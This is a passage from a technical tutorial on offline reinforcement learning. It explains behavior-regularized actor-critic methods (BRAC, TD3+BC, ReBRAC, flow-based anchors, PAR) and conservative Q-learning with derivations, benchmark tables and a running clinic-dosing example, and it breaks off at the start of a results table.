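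$$\Big(r + \gamma\big[\bar Q(s',a') - \alpha \hat D(s')\big] - Q_\psi(s,a)\Big)^2, \qquad a' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s'),$$

over the recorded transitions, and the actor maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[Q_\psi(s,a)\big] - \alpha \hat D(s)\Big].$$

The critic's estimate includes the penalties from the next state onward, and the actor's objective adds the penalty for the current state. Wu and colleagues call this version a value penalty. Their alternative sets $\alpha$ to zero in the critic's objective but keeps it in the actor's.

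In the clinic, a next state worth 6 and a reward of 1 gave a target of $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$. If $\alpha = 1$ and the policy diverges from the doctors by 0.5 in that next state, the value penalty lowers the target to $1 + 0.9 \times 5.5 = 5.95$. If the policy diverges that much at every later visit too, the discounted penalties add up to $0.5 \times (0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 4.5$. Training therefore favors actions that lead patients to states where the policy agrees with the doctors. With a penalty on the actor alone, the target stays at 6.4, and the penalty covers divergence at the current visit but not the later divergence that today's action leads to.

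Kostrikov, Tompson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization* that an actor penalty also does not stop the critic from extrapolating. A large enough error in the critic's estimates can outweigh the penalty. They dislike the value penalty because it makes the critic estimate the return minus future penalties instead of the return itself. In their method, the critic is the logarithm of the cloned policy's probability plus a learned offset, and training penalizes the slope of the offset with respect to the action. When the offset is nearly flat, the actions with the highest estimates are the ones the doctors were likely to take, so the actor stays near them without a separate divergence penalty.

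### The best policy under a KL penalty

With the KL divergence and a fixed critic, the actor's problem has an exact solution. In each state, the actor maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \alpha \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}.$$

Define a candidate policy that reweights the behavior policy by the exponential of the estimated value:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_b(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

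Taking logarithms gives $Q(s,a) = \alpha \log\big(\pi^*(a \mid s)/\pi_b(a \mid s)\big) + \alpha \log Z(s)$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\alpha \log Z(s) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

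Suppose the doctors choose among three doses, and the critic rates the rarest one highest:

| Dose | Doctors | Estimated value | Best policy, $\alpha = 1$ | Best policy, $\alpha = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70% | 5 | 23.5% | 63.2% |
| Double | 29% | 6 | 26.5% | 33.6% |
| Triple | 1% | 10 | 49.9% | 3.2% |

If the triple dose is really worth 10, the policy for $\alpha = 1$ is a great improvement. If it is really worth 3, that policy averages 4.3, below the doctors' 5.27. The policy for $\alpha = 4$ matches the doctors' average, because its gain from the double dose offsets the loss from its extra triple doses. In general, overestimating an action's value by $\Delta$ multiplies its odds against the others by $e^{\Delta/\alpha}$. For an error of 7, that factor is about 1,100 at $\alpha = 1$ and 5.8 at $\alpha = 4$. An action the doctors never take keeps a probability of zero at any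 $\alpha$, but in practice a cloned policy with a bell-shaped distribution gives every action some probability.

A learner can also approximate $\pi^*$ without evaluating the critic on new actions, by cloning the recorded actions with each one weighted by $e^{A(s,a)/\alpha}$. The advantage $A = Q - V$ is how much better the action is than the state's average. AWAC and implicit Q-learning (IQL) both extract their policies this way, and IQL also estimates its values from recorded actions only.

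Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, place this policy in a larger family, $\pi \propto \pi_b^{\lambda/\alpha} e^{Q/\alpha}$. Setting $\lambda = \alpha$ gives the KL solution. Setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores how often the doctors chose each action and only restricts the policy to actions they sometimes chose, so with $\alpha = 1$ the triple dose in the example would go to 98% of patients. A very large $\lambda$ amounts to imitation. Their algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ during training to keep the average log-probability of the policy's actions under the behavior policy at or above a chosen minimum.

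### What the ablations found

Wu and colleagues used four bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator: the hopper, the walker, the half-cheetah and a four-legged ant. For each, they trained a policy online until it was moderately good, then used it to collect five datasets of a million transitions each. One dataset has no added noise. In each of the other four, 40% of the transitions come from the trained policy, 40% from a noisy version of it and 20% from random actions. In two of these four, the noisy version acted at random with probability 0.1 or 0.3. In the other two, it added Gaussian noise to its actions, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.3.

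The experiments tried every combination of six actor learning rates and five penalty strengths for each variant and body, and kept the one with the best average return over the five datasets. In testing, most policies sampled ten actions at each step and took the one with the highest critic value, as BCQ does. The tested policy could therefore depart further from the data than the penalized actor.

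The table averages their final returns over the five datasets. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard online algorithm with no anchor.

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy, without noise | 1,241 | 4,206 | 1,202 | 1,439 |
| Behavior cloning | 1,251 | 3,908 | 559 | 1,205 |
| SAC | −918 | 5,883 | 453 | 140 |
| BCQ | 1,781 | 5,559 | 1,603 | 1,959 |
| BEAR | 2,015 | 5,326 | 1,476 | 2,536 |
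| BRAC, KL, actor penalty | 2,233 | 6,074 | 2,040 | 2,860 |
| BRAC, KL, value penalty | 2,561 | 6,169 | 2,389 | 3,096 |
| BRAC, MMD, actor penalty | 2,412 | 6,168 | 1,902 | 2,857 |
| BRAC, MMD, value penalty | 2,684 | 6,300 | 2,036 | 3,090 |

Both versions with a value penalty more than doubled the walker's original return. SAC, which does nothing to keep the policy close to the recorded behavior, did nearly as well on the half-cheetah but failed on the other three simulated robots.

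The ablations started from BEAR, which had the best published results on these tasks. BEAR adapts $\alpha$ during training, raising it when the policy exceeds its MMD limit and lowering it otherwise. At the recommended limit, $\alpha$ kept rising, which means the policy almost never satisfied the constraint. In effect, BEAR was applying a large penalty to the actor. A fixed $\alpha$ gave modestly but consistently better results.

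A single critic sometimes failed, for instance on the walker, while two worked well and four were only marginally better. Taking the lower of two estimates did slightly better than the weighted mixture of the lowest and highest estimates used in BCQ and BEAR, except on the hopper.

Penalizing value usually worked a little better than penalizing only the actor. With KL, the difference in the table ranges from 2% on the half-cheetah to 17% on the hopper. But the value penalty was slightly more sensitive to its settings.

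The choice of divergence made no consistent difference. Wu and colleagues tried MMD and KL with a cloned policy. They also tried KL and the Wasserstein distance without one, using a second network to estimate the divergence directly. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The two versions without a cloned policy performed about as well but were harder to tune. Two other divergences, meant to match only the support, gave no clear benefit.

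This result counts against BEAR's argument that a policy should match the support of the data rather than their distribution, but it doesn't refute it, because every dataset came from one policy plus noise. Wu and colleagues suspect that such noise varies the states more than the actions within any one state, and they expect the distinction between support and distribution to matter in other problems. It did matter in Singh and colleagues' maze, where the behavior was erratic in some places and consistent in others.

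Tuning affected the comparisons more than most of the components did. Kumar and colleagues had found KL worse than MMD on the hopper and walker, but Wu and colleagues got a similar result by running KL with settings tuned for MMD. With settings tuned for KL, it did as well as MMD. Wu and colleagues used the simulator for all this tuning. They found that the critic's average estimate was a poor guide to choosing settings without the simulator, even among runs whose values looked reasonable. In preliminary tests on smaller datasets, they struggled to find settings that worked across random seeds.

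### One squared-error term

In 2021, Fujimoto and Gu reduced the anchor to a single term. Their method, TD3+BC, starts from TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm whose policy picks one definite action in each state. The only essential change is in the actor's objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - \|\pi(s)-a\|^2\Big],$$

with $Q$ rescaled so that one value of $\lambda$ suits different tasks. A larger $\lambda$ now means a weaker anchor. There is no cloned policy and no penalty on the critic.

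Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) show in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* that the squared term in TD3+BC equals the squared distance to the average action recorded in that state, plus a constant. If half the doctors give a low dose and half give a high one, the term pulls the policy toward a medium dose that no doctor gave.

Newer methods reported large gains over TD3+BC, but many also used bigger networks or other training tricks. In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) added such changes to TD3+BC. Their version, ReBRAC, also restores BRAC's penalty on the critic, with its own weight, and measures it as the squared distance between the policy's next action and the recorded next action. ReBRAC has three hidden layers instead of two, and its critic uses layer normalization, which rescales each layer's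 outputs to a standard size. It trains with larger batches on locomotion data and uses a discount factor of 0.999 on AntMaze.

They tuned each method on four random seeds and tested it on ten new ones. ReBRAC's average D4RL scores were 81.2 on 18 locomotion datasets, 76.8 on AntMaze and 58.6 on the robot hand. Tuned TD3+BC scored 70.3, 28.7 and 49.9. They then removed one change at a time, with four seeds:

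| Version | Locomotion | AntMaze | Robot hand | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, tuned | 71.8 | 27.9 | 53.5 | 58.3 |
| ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| No actor penalty | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| No critic penalty | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| No layer normalization | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 38.0 |
| No third hidden layer | 78.5 | 18.1 | 59.0 | 61.9 |

The actor penalty is essential to ReBRAC's performance, while the critic penalty hardly matters, which fits the small advantage that Wu and colleagues found for value penalties. But the actor penalty is not enough by itself, because without layer normalization ReBRAC loses almost half its score and fails completely on AntMaze. Layer normalization probably helps by limiting how wildly the critic extrapolates, a problem that behavior regularization also addresses. The earlier work on diverging Q-values also attributed the divergence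 to networks without layer normalization.

The discount factor is just as important on AntMaze, where the default of 0.99 cuts the score to 21.0. A goal reward 400 steps away is multiplied by $0.99^{400} \approx 0.02$ with the default and by $0.999^{400} \approx 0.67$ with ReBRAC's setting. No single change explains ReBRAC's gain over TD3+BC, since adding any one of its changes to TD3+BC raised the overall score to at most 61.9.

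Tarasov and colleagues also estimated how good a policy to expect after trying a limited number of settings in the simulator. A clinic that can deploy only one policy is limited to one try. With one randomly chosen setting, ReBRAC scores 62.0 on locomotion and 44.1 on the robot hand, below IQL's 65.0 and 53.1. It overtakes IQL after two tries on locomotion and three on the robot hand. On AntMaze it leads from the first try, with 67.9 against 29.8.

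### Anchors with more than one peak

To represent doctors who split between a low and a high dose, the anchor needs a distribution with two peaks. Recent methods use flow or diffusion models, the kinds of generative model behind many image generators. A flow model turns random noise into an action by moving it along a learned velocity field $v_\theta$. For training, one draws noise $\epsilon$, a recorded action $a$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and forms the point $a_t = (1-t)\epsilon + ta$ between them. The network learns to predict the direction of travel:

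$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(s,t,a_t) - (a-\epsilon)\big\|^2.$$

To produce an action, the model starts from fresh noise and follows the velocity in several small steps, often ten. Diffusion models work similarly, by removing noise step by step.

Such a model clones well, but it is hard to improve with a critic. Raising the estimated value of the final action means passing gradients back through every step, which is slow and unstable. Flow Q-Learning (2025) avoids this by training two policies. A flow model clones the data, and a separate actor $\pi_\omega$ maps noise to an action in a single step. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the actor's loss in *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* as

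$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-Q(s,\pi_\omega(s,\epsilon)) + \alpha\,\big\|\pi_\omega(s,\epsilon) - a_\theta(s,\epsilon)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $a_\theta(s,\epsilon)$ is the action that the flow model produces from the same noise. This is TD3+BC's squared term with a different reference point. Noise that the flow turns into a low dose anchors the actor to a low dose, and noise that it turns into a high dose anchors it to a high one, so the two groups of doctors no longer average out.

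The one-step actor may still be too simple to follow a complicated distribution. Doo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) show this in *Q-Flow* with recorded actions that lie along two-dimensional spirals. Flow Q-Learning blurred the spirals even under a strong anchor. Optimizing the flow itself through all its steps reproduced the spirals under a strong anchor but was unstable under a weak one.

Their method, Q-Flow, optimizes the flow without passing gradients through its steps. Given a half-formed action $x_t$, the rest of the flow's path is fixed, so $x_t$ is worth exactly what the finished action will be worth. A second value network $V(s,x_t,t)$ learns to predict this. The flow then trains towards the target

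$$(a-\epsilon) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_{x_t} V(s,x_t,t).$$

The first part is the ordinary behavior-cloning target, which keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior. The second part shifts the path towards better actions, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

Doo and colleagues compared methods on OGBench under two protocols, each with ten environments of five tasks. The stronger protocol uses more critics, lowers value estimates where the critics disagree, and in some tasks plans several actions at a time. The two protocols also use different tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

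| Method | Reference for the anchor | Standard protocol | Stronger protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | Recorded action | 31.0 | 39.1 |
| Flow optimized through all its steps | Recorded actions, through the cloning loss | 28.6 | 10.0 |
| Flow Q-Learning | Flow model's action | 43.8 | 35.4 |
| Q-Flow | Recorded actions, through the cloning loss | 54.4 | 47.5 |

Under the standard protocol, the flow anchor seems much better than ReBRAC's. Under the stronger protocol, ReBRAC overtakes Flow Q-Learning and has the best score of any method on the largest ant maze, 54% against Q-Flow's 41%. Q-Flow keeps the highest average but fails every attempt at a 4×4 puzzle with sparse rewards. As in Tarasov and colleagues' study, part of a method's apparent advantage depends on how well the methods it is compared with were trained.

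Lee and colleagues make the flow anchor cheaper. Flow Q-Learning has to run the whole flow at every training step to find its reference action. Flow anchoring checks one random point on the straight line from the noise to the actor's action, and compares the direction of that line with the velocity there:

$$\mathcal L_B = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\big(\pi_\omega(s,\epsilon)-\epsilon\big) - v_\theta(s,t,a_{t,\omega})\Big\|^2, \qquad a_{t,\omega} = (1-t)\epsilon + t\,\pi_\omega(s,\epsilon).$$

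The average squared Wasserstein distance between the actor's distribution and the flow's is provably at most $e^{2L}\mathcal L_B$, where $L$ limits how quickly the velocity changes with position. The two distributions are therefore identical when the loss $\mathcal L_B$ is zero. When the loss is positive, the bound can be very loose, since $e^{2L}$ is already about 400 at $L = 3$.

Lee and colleagues' full algorithm, FAN, also has a critic that learns the distribution of returns instead of only the average. FAN solved all its 3×3 puzzle tasks, where Flow Q-Learning's success rate was 30%, and the two tied at 60% on a task in which the ant moves a ball. Each training update was 5 to 14 times faster than in other methods that learn a distribution of returns. To test the anchor separately, Lee and colleagues kept the critic and replaced the anchor with those of ReBRAC and Flow Q-Learning. Flow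 anchoring was best, or within 5% of the best, on four of five tasks. On D4RL's robot hand, however, FAN scored 53 and ReBRAC 59, so a single reference action is sometimes enough.

### When the recorded actions are poor

A penalty that never fades should also limit how much a policy can improve. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that TD3+BC's objective cannot settle on the best policy if the recorded actions are not the best ones and $\lambda$ is finite. At the best action, the critic's estimate peaks, so its slope is zero, but the squared term still pulls the policy towards the data.

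The paper's test has a single state, two-dimensional actions with value $-\|a\|^2$, and recorded actions centered on $(2,2)$, so the best action is $(0,0)$. The objective's optimum is $(2,2)/(1+\lambda)$, which is halfway between the recorded center and the best action at $\lambda = 1$ and approaches $(0,0)$ only as $\lambda$ grows without limit. In the experiment, versions with squared-error, KL and likelihood penalties all settled between these two points.

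The theorem is stated for recorded actions that differ from the best one, but Choi and colleagues' result narrows it to consistent mistakes, which are what cause the cap. The squared term pulls only towards the average recorded action. If an expert's actions carry noise that cancels out on average, as in BCQ's test with a noisy demonstrator, the term still pulls towards the best action even though nearly every recorded action is wrong.

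The proposed remedy, PAR, changes what the actor imitates in the second half of training. It compares two directions from the actor's current action, one towards the recorded action and one towards the action of a slowly updated copy of the actor. If the second direction aligns better with the critic's gradient, PAR uses the copy's action as the target instead of the recorded one. It gives this new target little weight if its estimated value is unusual for the state.

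On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, PAR raised TD3+BC's average score from 75.3 to 87.7, and its hopper medium-replay score from 60.9 to 101.4. Loosening the constraint toward recorded behavior helped only when the weighting was there as a safeguard. Without the weighting, the average was 74.3, slightly below plain TD3+BC, mainly because performance fell on the medium-expert data.

The cap also explains less of TD3+BC's weakness than the gain suggests. ReBRAC imitates the recorded actions until the end of training, yet it averages 88.5 on the same nine datasets in Tarasov and colleagues' results. With a better critic and well-chosen penalties, a policy that keeps imitating the recorded actions can do just as well on this benchmark.

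### One improvement step or several

A learner could also get further from poor data by improving on the doctors, then treating the new policy as the reference and improving on that. With an exact KL penalty and a fixed critic, two steps with penalty weight $\alpha$ give a policy proportional to $\pi_b\, e^{2Q/\alpha}$, the same as one step with weight $\alpha/2$. With a squared-distance penalty, the critic's slope can change from one step to the next, and Choi and colleagues prove that two steps can reach actions that no single step reaches.

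They tested this with chains of up to four TD3+BC actors. The first imitates the data, and each later one stays near its predecessor. A total step size $T$, divided equally among the actors, determines how far the chain may move, so that a larger $T$ means a weaker anchor. The table gives average scores over nine D4RL locomotion datasets and a range of values of $T$:

| Total step size $T$ | One actor | Two | Three | Four |
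|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
| 1.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 79.9 |
| 10 to 40 | 19.3 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 41.4 |

With a strong anchor, the number of steps makes little difference. With a weaker one, a single actor soon fails but four actors still do well. That wider margin for error is valuable when nobody can tune the anchor in a simulator.

However, the moving anchor does not seem to be the reason. In a control experiment, Choi and colleagues tied all the later actors to the first one. Moving the anchor scored 0.73 points lower on average than this control, with gains on some tasks and losses on others. A more plausible explanation is that the chain uses only its first actor to supply actions for the critic's backups, and its last actor to act. In a chain of four, the first actor takes just a quarter of the total step. It stayed closer to the recorded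 next actions than ordinary TD3+BC did, while the last actor moved further away. For $T$ between 1.5 and 10, the last actor scored 9.1 points more than the first. For $T$ between 12 and 20, it had no advantage.

Repeated steps can also do harm. With IQL's critic, which does not depend on the actor, extra steps helped on the hopper's medium-replay data, but on two expert datasets they ruined policies that had scored well after a single step.

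### Fine-tuning after the data are gone

Many systems train offline and then continue to learn online. Most methods keep sampling the old log during the online phase, but privacy rules or licenses may require its deletion. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) shows that the behavior penalty then harms learning. Without the log, the cloning loss fits the behavior model to the agent's own recent actions. The model's actions become less varied, the agent collects narrower data, and the critic can no longer tell good states from bad ones.

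Their remedy is to freeze the behavior model at the end of offline training and keep updating the critic. In implicit flow Q-learning, one of the methods they tested, a flow model generates several actions and the critic selects the one with the highest estimated value, much like BCQ without its perturbation network. Freezing the flow model keeps the range of candidate actions the same, while further critic updates improve the choice among them.

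Across 35 OGBench tasks, freezing helped this method, Flow Q-Learning, and a third method that plans short sequences of actions. On a task with two cubes, the final success rate was 85% with freezing from the start of online training, compared with 71% when cloning continued for the first 200,000 of a million online steps. On the ball-moving task, the rates were 71% and 49%. Cloning throughout did worst, with rates of 40% and 19% on these two tasks and complete failure in other experiments. Changing the weight of the cloning loss by a factor of ten in either direction did not prevent the collapse. Filling the new log with 25,000 transitions from the pretrained policy prevented it, but freezing still gave much better results.

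The frozen model has to represent the behavior well. When Islam and colleagues replaced the flow in implicit flow Q-learning with a single bell curve, online learning failed. ReBRAC also collapsed, with or without its cloning penalty. The ReBRAC result is weaker evidence about the shape of the distribution, because ReBRAC has no separate behavior model to freeze, and without the penalty nothing kept it close to the recorded behavior. Flow Q-Learning likewise fell to zero when they removed the link between its actor and the frozen flow.

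Implicit flow Q-learning with a frozen flow improved online even after pretraining on noisy or exploratory data, presumably because the data contained good actions for the critic to select. But a frozen flow cannot learn new actions, and Islam and colleagues expect that it would have to adapt if the environment changed substantially after pretraining.

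## CQL: estimating unfamiliar actions low

BCQ, SPIBB and BRAC restrict or penalize the policy. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), introduced by Kumar and colleagues in 2020, leaves the actor unconstrained and changes the critic. It trains the critic to give low estimates to actions that are rare in the log, so an actor trained to maximize those estimates seldom moves towards those actions. CQL needs no model of the behavior policy and adds about 20 lines of code to soft actor-critic.

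### Three versions of the loss

An ordinary critic minimizes the squared Bellman error, which ties down its estimates only at recorded actions. The simplest version of CQL adds a penalty on the estimates of actions drawn from a chosen distribution $\mu$:

$$\min_Q\;\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] \;+\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y(s,a))^2\big].$$

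Here $y(s,a)$ is the usual backup target, and $\mu$ is typically the current policy. The squared error keeps each estimate near its target, and this effect is stronger for common actions than for rare ones because common actions contribute more terms. The penalty therefore lowers the estimates for rare actions most.

This simple loss also lowers well-recorded actions, which need no correction. A balanced version raises the estimates of recorded actions at the same time:

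$$\min_Q\;\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\hat\pi_b}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) \;+\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y(s,a))^2\big].$$

If $\mu$ equals the behavior policy, the two new terms cancel. Kumar and colleagues prove that the actions whose values the loss raises must come from the behavior policy. With any other distribution, the loss would overestimate the value of some policy.

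The practical version also chooses $\mu$ automatically, as the distribution that maximizes the average estimate plus its own entropy, a measure of randomness. That distribution is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and substituting it gives

$$\min_Q\;\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_b}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] \;+\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y(s,a))^2\big].$$

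The log-sum-exp is a smooth maximum. For estimates of 5, 6 and 10 it is 10.02, so the penalty falls almost entirely on the action rated 10. The bracket also equals the behavior-cloning loss for the policy proportional to $e^{Q}$. In effect, CQL trains one network to predict both returns and what the doctors did, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

When actions are continuous, Kumar and colleagues estimate the log-sum-exp from ten uniformly random actions and ten sampled from the actor. This estimate is noisy for the robot hand, whose actions have 24 dimensions, and a variant that weights the actions by the previous policy trained more stably.

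### How the penalty can reverse a ranking

Suppose that in one state the doctors give the standard dose to 90% of patients and the double dose to 10%. The backup targets are 0.5 and 0.8. Setting the derivative of the balanced loss to zero for each action gives

$$Q(a) = y(a) - \alpha\Big(\frac{\mu(a)}{\hat\pi_b(a)} - 1\Big).$$

The adjustment is proportional to the density ratio minus one. If the current policy gives the double dose to 90% of patients and $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimates become

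$$Q(\text{standard}) = 0.5 - 0.1\Big(\frac{0.1}{0.9}-1\Big) \approx 0.589, \qquad Q(\text{double}) = 0.8 - 0.1\Big(\frac{0.9}{0.1}-1\Big) = 0.$$

The standard dose now looks better, although its target is lower. The other two losses reverse the ranking as well:

| Dose | Doctors | Target | Simple loss | Balanced loss | Log-sum-exp loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 0.5 | 0.489 | 0.589 | 0.541 |
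| Double | 10% | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.428 |

Whether the reversal is wise depends on how many patients the target of 0.8 is based on, but the formula makes the same adjustment for two patients as for 10,000. SPIBB would treat the estimate for the double dose as unreliable with two patients, and would give everyone the double dose with 10,000. Kumar and colleagues note that multiplying the squared error by the size of the dataset would change the adjustment to $\alpha(\mu-\hat\pi_b)/N(s,a)$, which approaches zero as records accumulate. However, their experiments did not use this weighting.

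The reversal is also only one step of training. If $\mu$ follows the actor and the actor stops choosing the double dose, the estimate for that dose rises to 0.9, above its target. An actor that always switched to the highest-rated action would keep alternating between the doses, while one that changes slowly settles where both doses have the same estimate, which happens here when 37% of patients get the double dose. For such reasons, Kumar and colleagues set the actor's learning rate to a tenth of the critic's.

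### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 3.1 covers the simple loss with finitely many states and actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every recorded state and every action,

$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a) \;\le\; Q^\pi(s,a) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\frac{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}{\hat\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\frac{C R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{N(s_t,a_t)}}\Big],$$

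where both sums run along the future path from $(s,a)$, and the constant $C$ depends on $\delta$ and on how random the process is. The last term allows for sampling error. If $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh it, every estimate is a lower bound on the true value.

An actor needs less than that, since only the average estimate over its own actions affects the value of its policy. Theorem 3.2 covers the balanced loss with $\mu = \pi$. Writing $\chi^2(s)$ for the chi-squared divergence of $\pi$ from the recorded behavior in state $s$, it gives

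$$\hat V^\pi(s) \;\le\; V^\pi(s) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \chi^2(s_t)\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \frac{C R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{N(s_t)}}\Big].$$

In the example, the policy that gives 90% of patients the double dose is worth 0.77 if the targets are right. Its estimated value is 0.06 with the balanced loss and −0.04 with the simple loss. The balanced bound is tighter, but it holds only on average, since the standard dose is estimated at 0.589, above its true value of 0.5.

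Both theorems assume a fixed policy. Theorem 3.3 lets the policy change, provided that the new actor stays within a total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the policy $\pi_Q \propto e^{\hat Q}$. The estimated value is still a lower bound if, in every state,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_Q}\Big[\frac{\pi_Q(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a \mid s)} - 1\Big] \;\ge\; \varepsilon\,\max_a \frac{\pi_Q(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a \mid s)}.$$

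If $\pi_Q$ gives the double dose to half the patients and the doctors give it to 10%, the left side is 1.78 and the largest ratio is 5, so $\varepsilon$ can be at most 0.36. The actor may then give the double dose to between 14% and 86% of patients.

Theorem 3.4 concerns the gap between familiar and unfamiliar actions. For a large enough $\alpha$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\hat Q] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\hat Q] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[Q] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[Q],$$

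where $Q$ comes from exact backups without a penalty. In the example, the doctors' behavior goes from 0.24 worse than $\mu$ to 0.47 better. If a network overrates an unfamiliar action, this widening can keep the error from deciding the actor's choice.

According to Theorem 3.5, the policy with the highest estimated value under the balanced loss is also the solution of

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\hat M) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[\chi^2(s)\big],$$

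where $\hat M$ is the process estimated from the log and $d^\pi$ is the share of time that $\pi$ spends in each state of it. This is BRAC's value penalty with a chi-squared divergence. So with finitely many states and actions, CQL is behavior regularization too, even though its loss never mentions a constraint on the actor. In the example, the optimum gives the double dose to 23.5% of patients, compared with 69% under a KL penalty with the same $\alpha$. An actor that treats the critic as fixed goes further, to the 37% found above, because it ignores how the penalty grows as it moves.

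Theorem 3.6 is a safe-improvement guarantee like SPIBB's. With high probability, the policy falls short of the recorded behavior by at most

$$\zeta = 2\Big(\frac{C_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma R_{\max} C_T}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\Big[\sqrt{\frac{|A|\,(\chi^2(s)+1)}{N(s)}}\Big] \;-\; \big[J(\pi,\hat M) - J(\hat\pi_b,\hat M)\big],$$

where $C_r$ and $C_T$ are constants for the noise in rewards and transitions. The last bracket is the predicted improvement, and it is at least $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ times the average chi-squared divergence, since otherwise the penalized optimum would have been the behavior itself. One step of the proof has a gap. It bounds the error in the baseline's return by the error at the states that the new policy visits, but the baseline may spend its time in other states with fewer records.

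### Actions with no records, and the size of α

All these derivations divide by $\hat\pi_b(a \mid s)$, so Kumar and colleagues assume for simplicity that every action has a positive frequency in every recorded state. This excludes the unrecorded actions that cause the worst extrapolation error. For an unrecorded action in a table, no squared error opposes the penalty, so the simple and balanced losses push the estimate down without limit. The paper suggests clamping estimates to a fixed range if necessary. In a network, nearby recorded actions hold the estimate up, and the theorems give the right direction for the correction but don't determine its size.

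The theory also requires a minimum $\alpha$. For Theorem 3.2 it is

$$\alpha \;>\; \frac{C R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\max_{s}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}\;\chi^2(s)}.$$

If $C$ were 1 and every state in the clinic had a divergence of 1.78, the threshold would be 0.56 with 100 records per state and 0.056 with 10,000. But nobody knows $C$ for a real log, and when states are continuous, most have only one record. The threshold is infinite if the policy copies the doctors exactly in even one state, because the divergence there is zero and the penalty cannot offset any sampling error. The paper's appendix gives a stricter version that counts records of each state-action pair.

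In practice, Kumar and colleagues set $\alpha$ differently. For continuous control, they chose a budget $\tau$ for the bracket in the log-sum-exp loss. Training raises $\alpha$ when the bracket exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise. With a budget of 2, $\alpha$ rose into the millions in some runs and the estimates fell to about −1,000,000. A budget of 10 worked for locomotion, but the estimates diverged upwards on some human demonstrations, so they used a budget of 5 there. On one AntMaze dataset, the policy reached the goal 53% of the time with the adaptive $\alpha$ and 21% with a fixed $\alpha$ of 5. They chose the budget by inspecting estimates on the recorded data, which a clinic could also do. On Atari, they used fixed values of $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 4, depending on the dataset.

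The appendix extends the lower bound beyond tabular critics. For a critic that is linear in fixed features, the bound holds on average over the recorded states if $\alpha$ is also large enough to offset the error from targets that the features cannot represent. For a neural network, the proof assumes a single small gradient step per backup and treats the network as linear in its parameters during that step, an approximation suited to extremely wide networks. Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of ordinary deep networks to future work.

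### Results by kind of data

The advantage of CQL over earlier methods depended strongly on who had collected the data. The table averages D4RL scores over the hopper, walker and half-cheetah:

| Data | Cloning | BEAR | BRAC, value penalty | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
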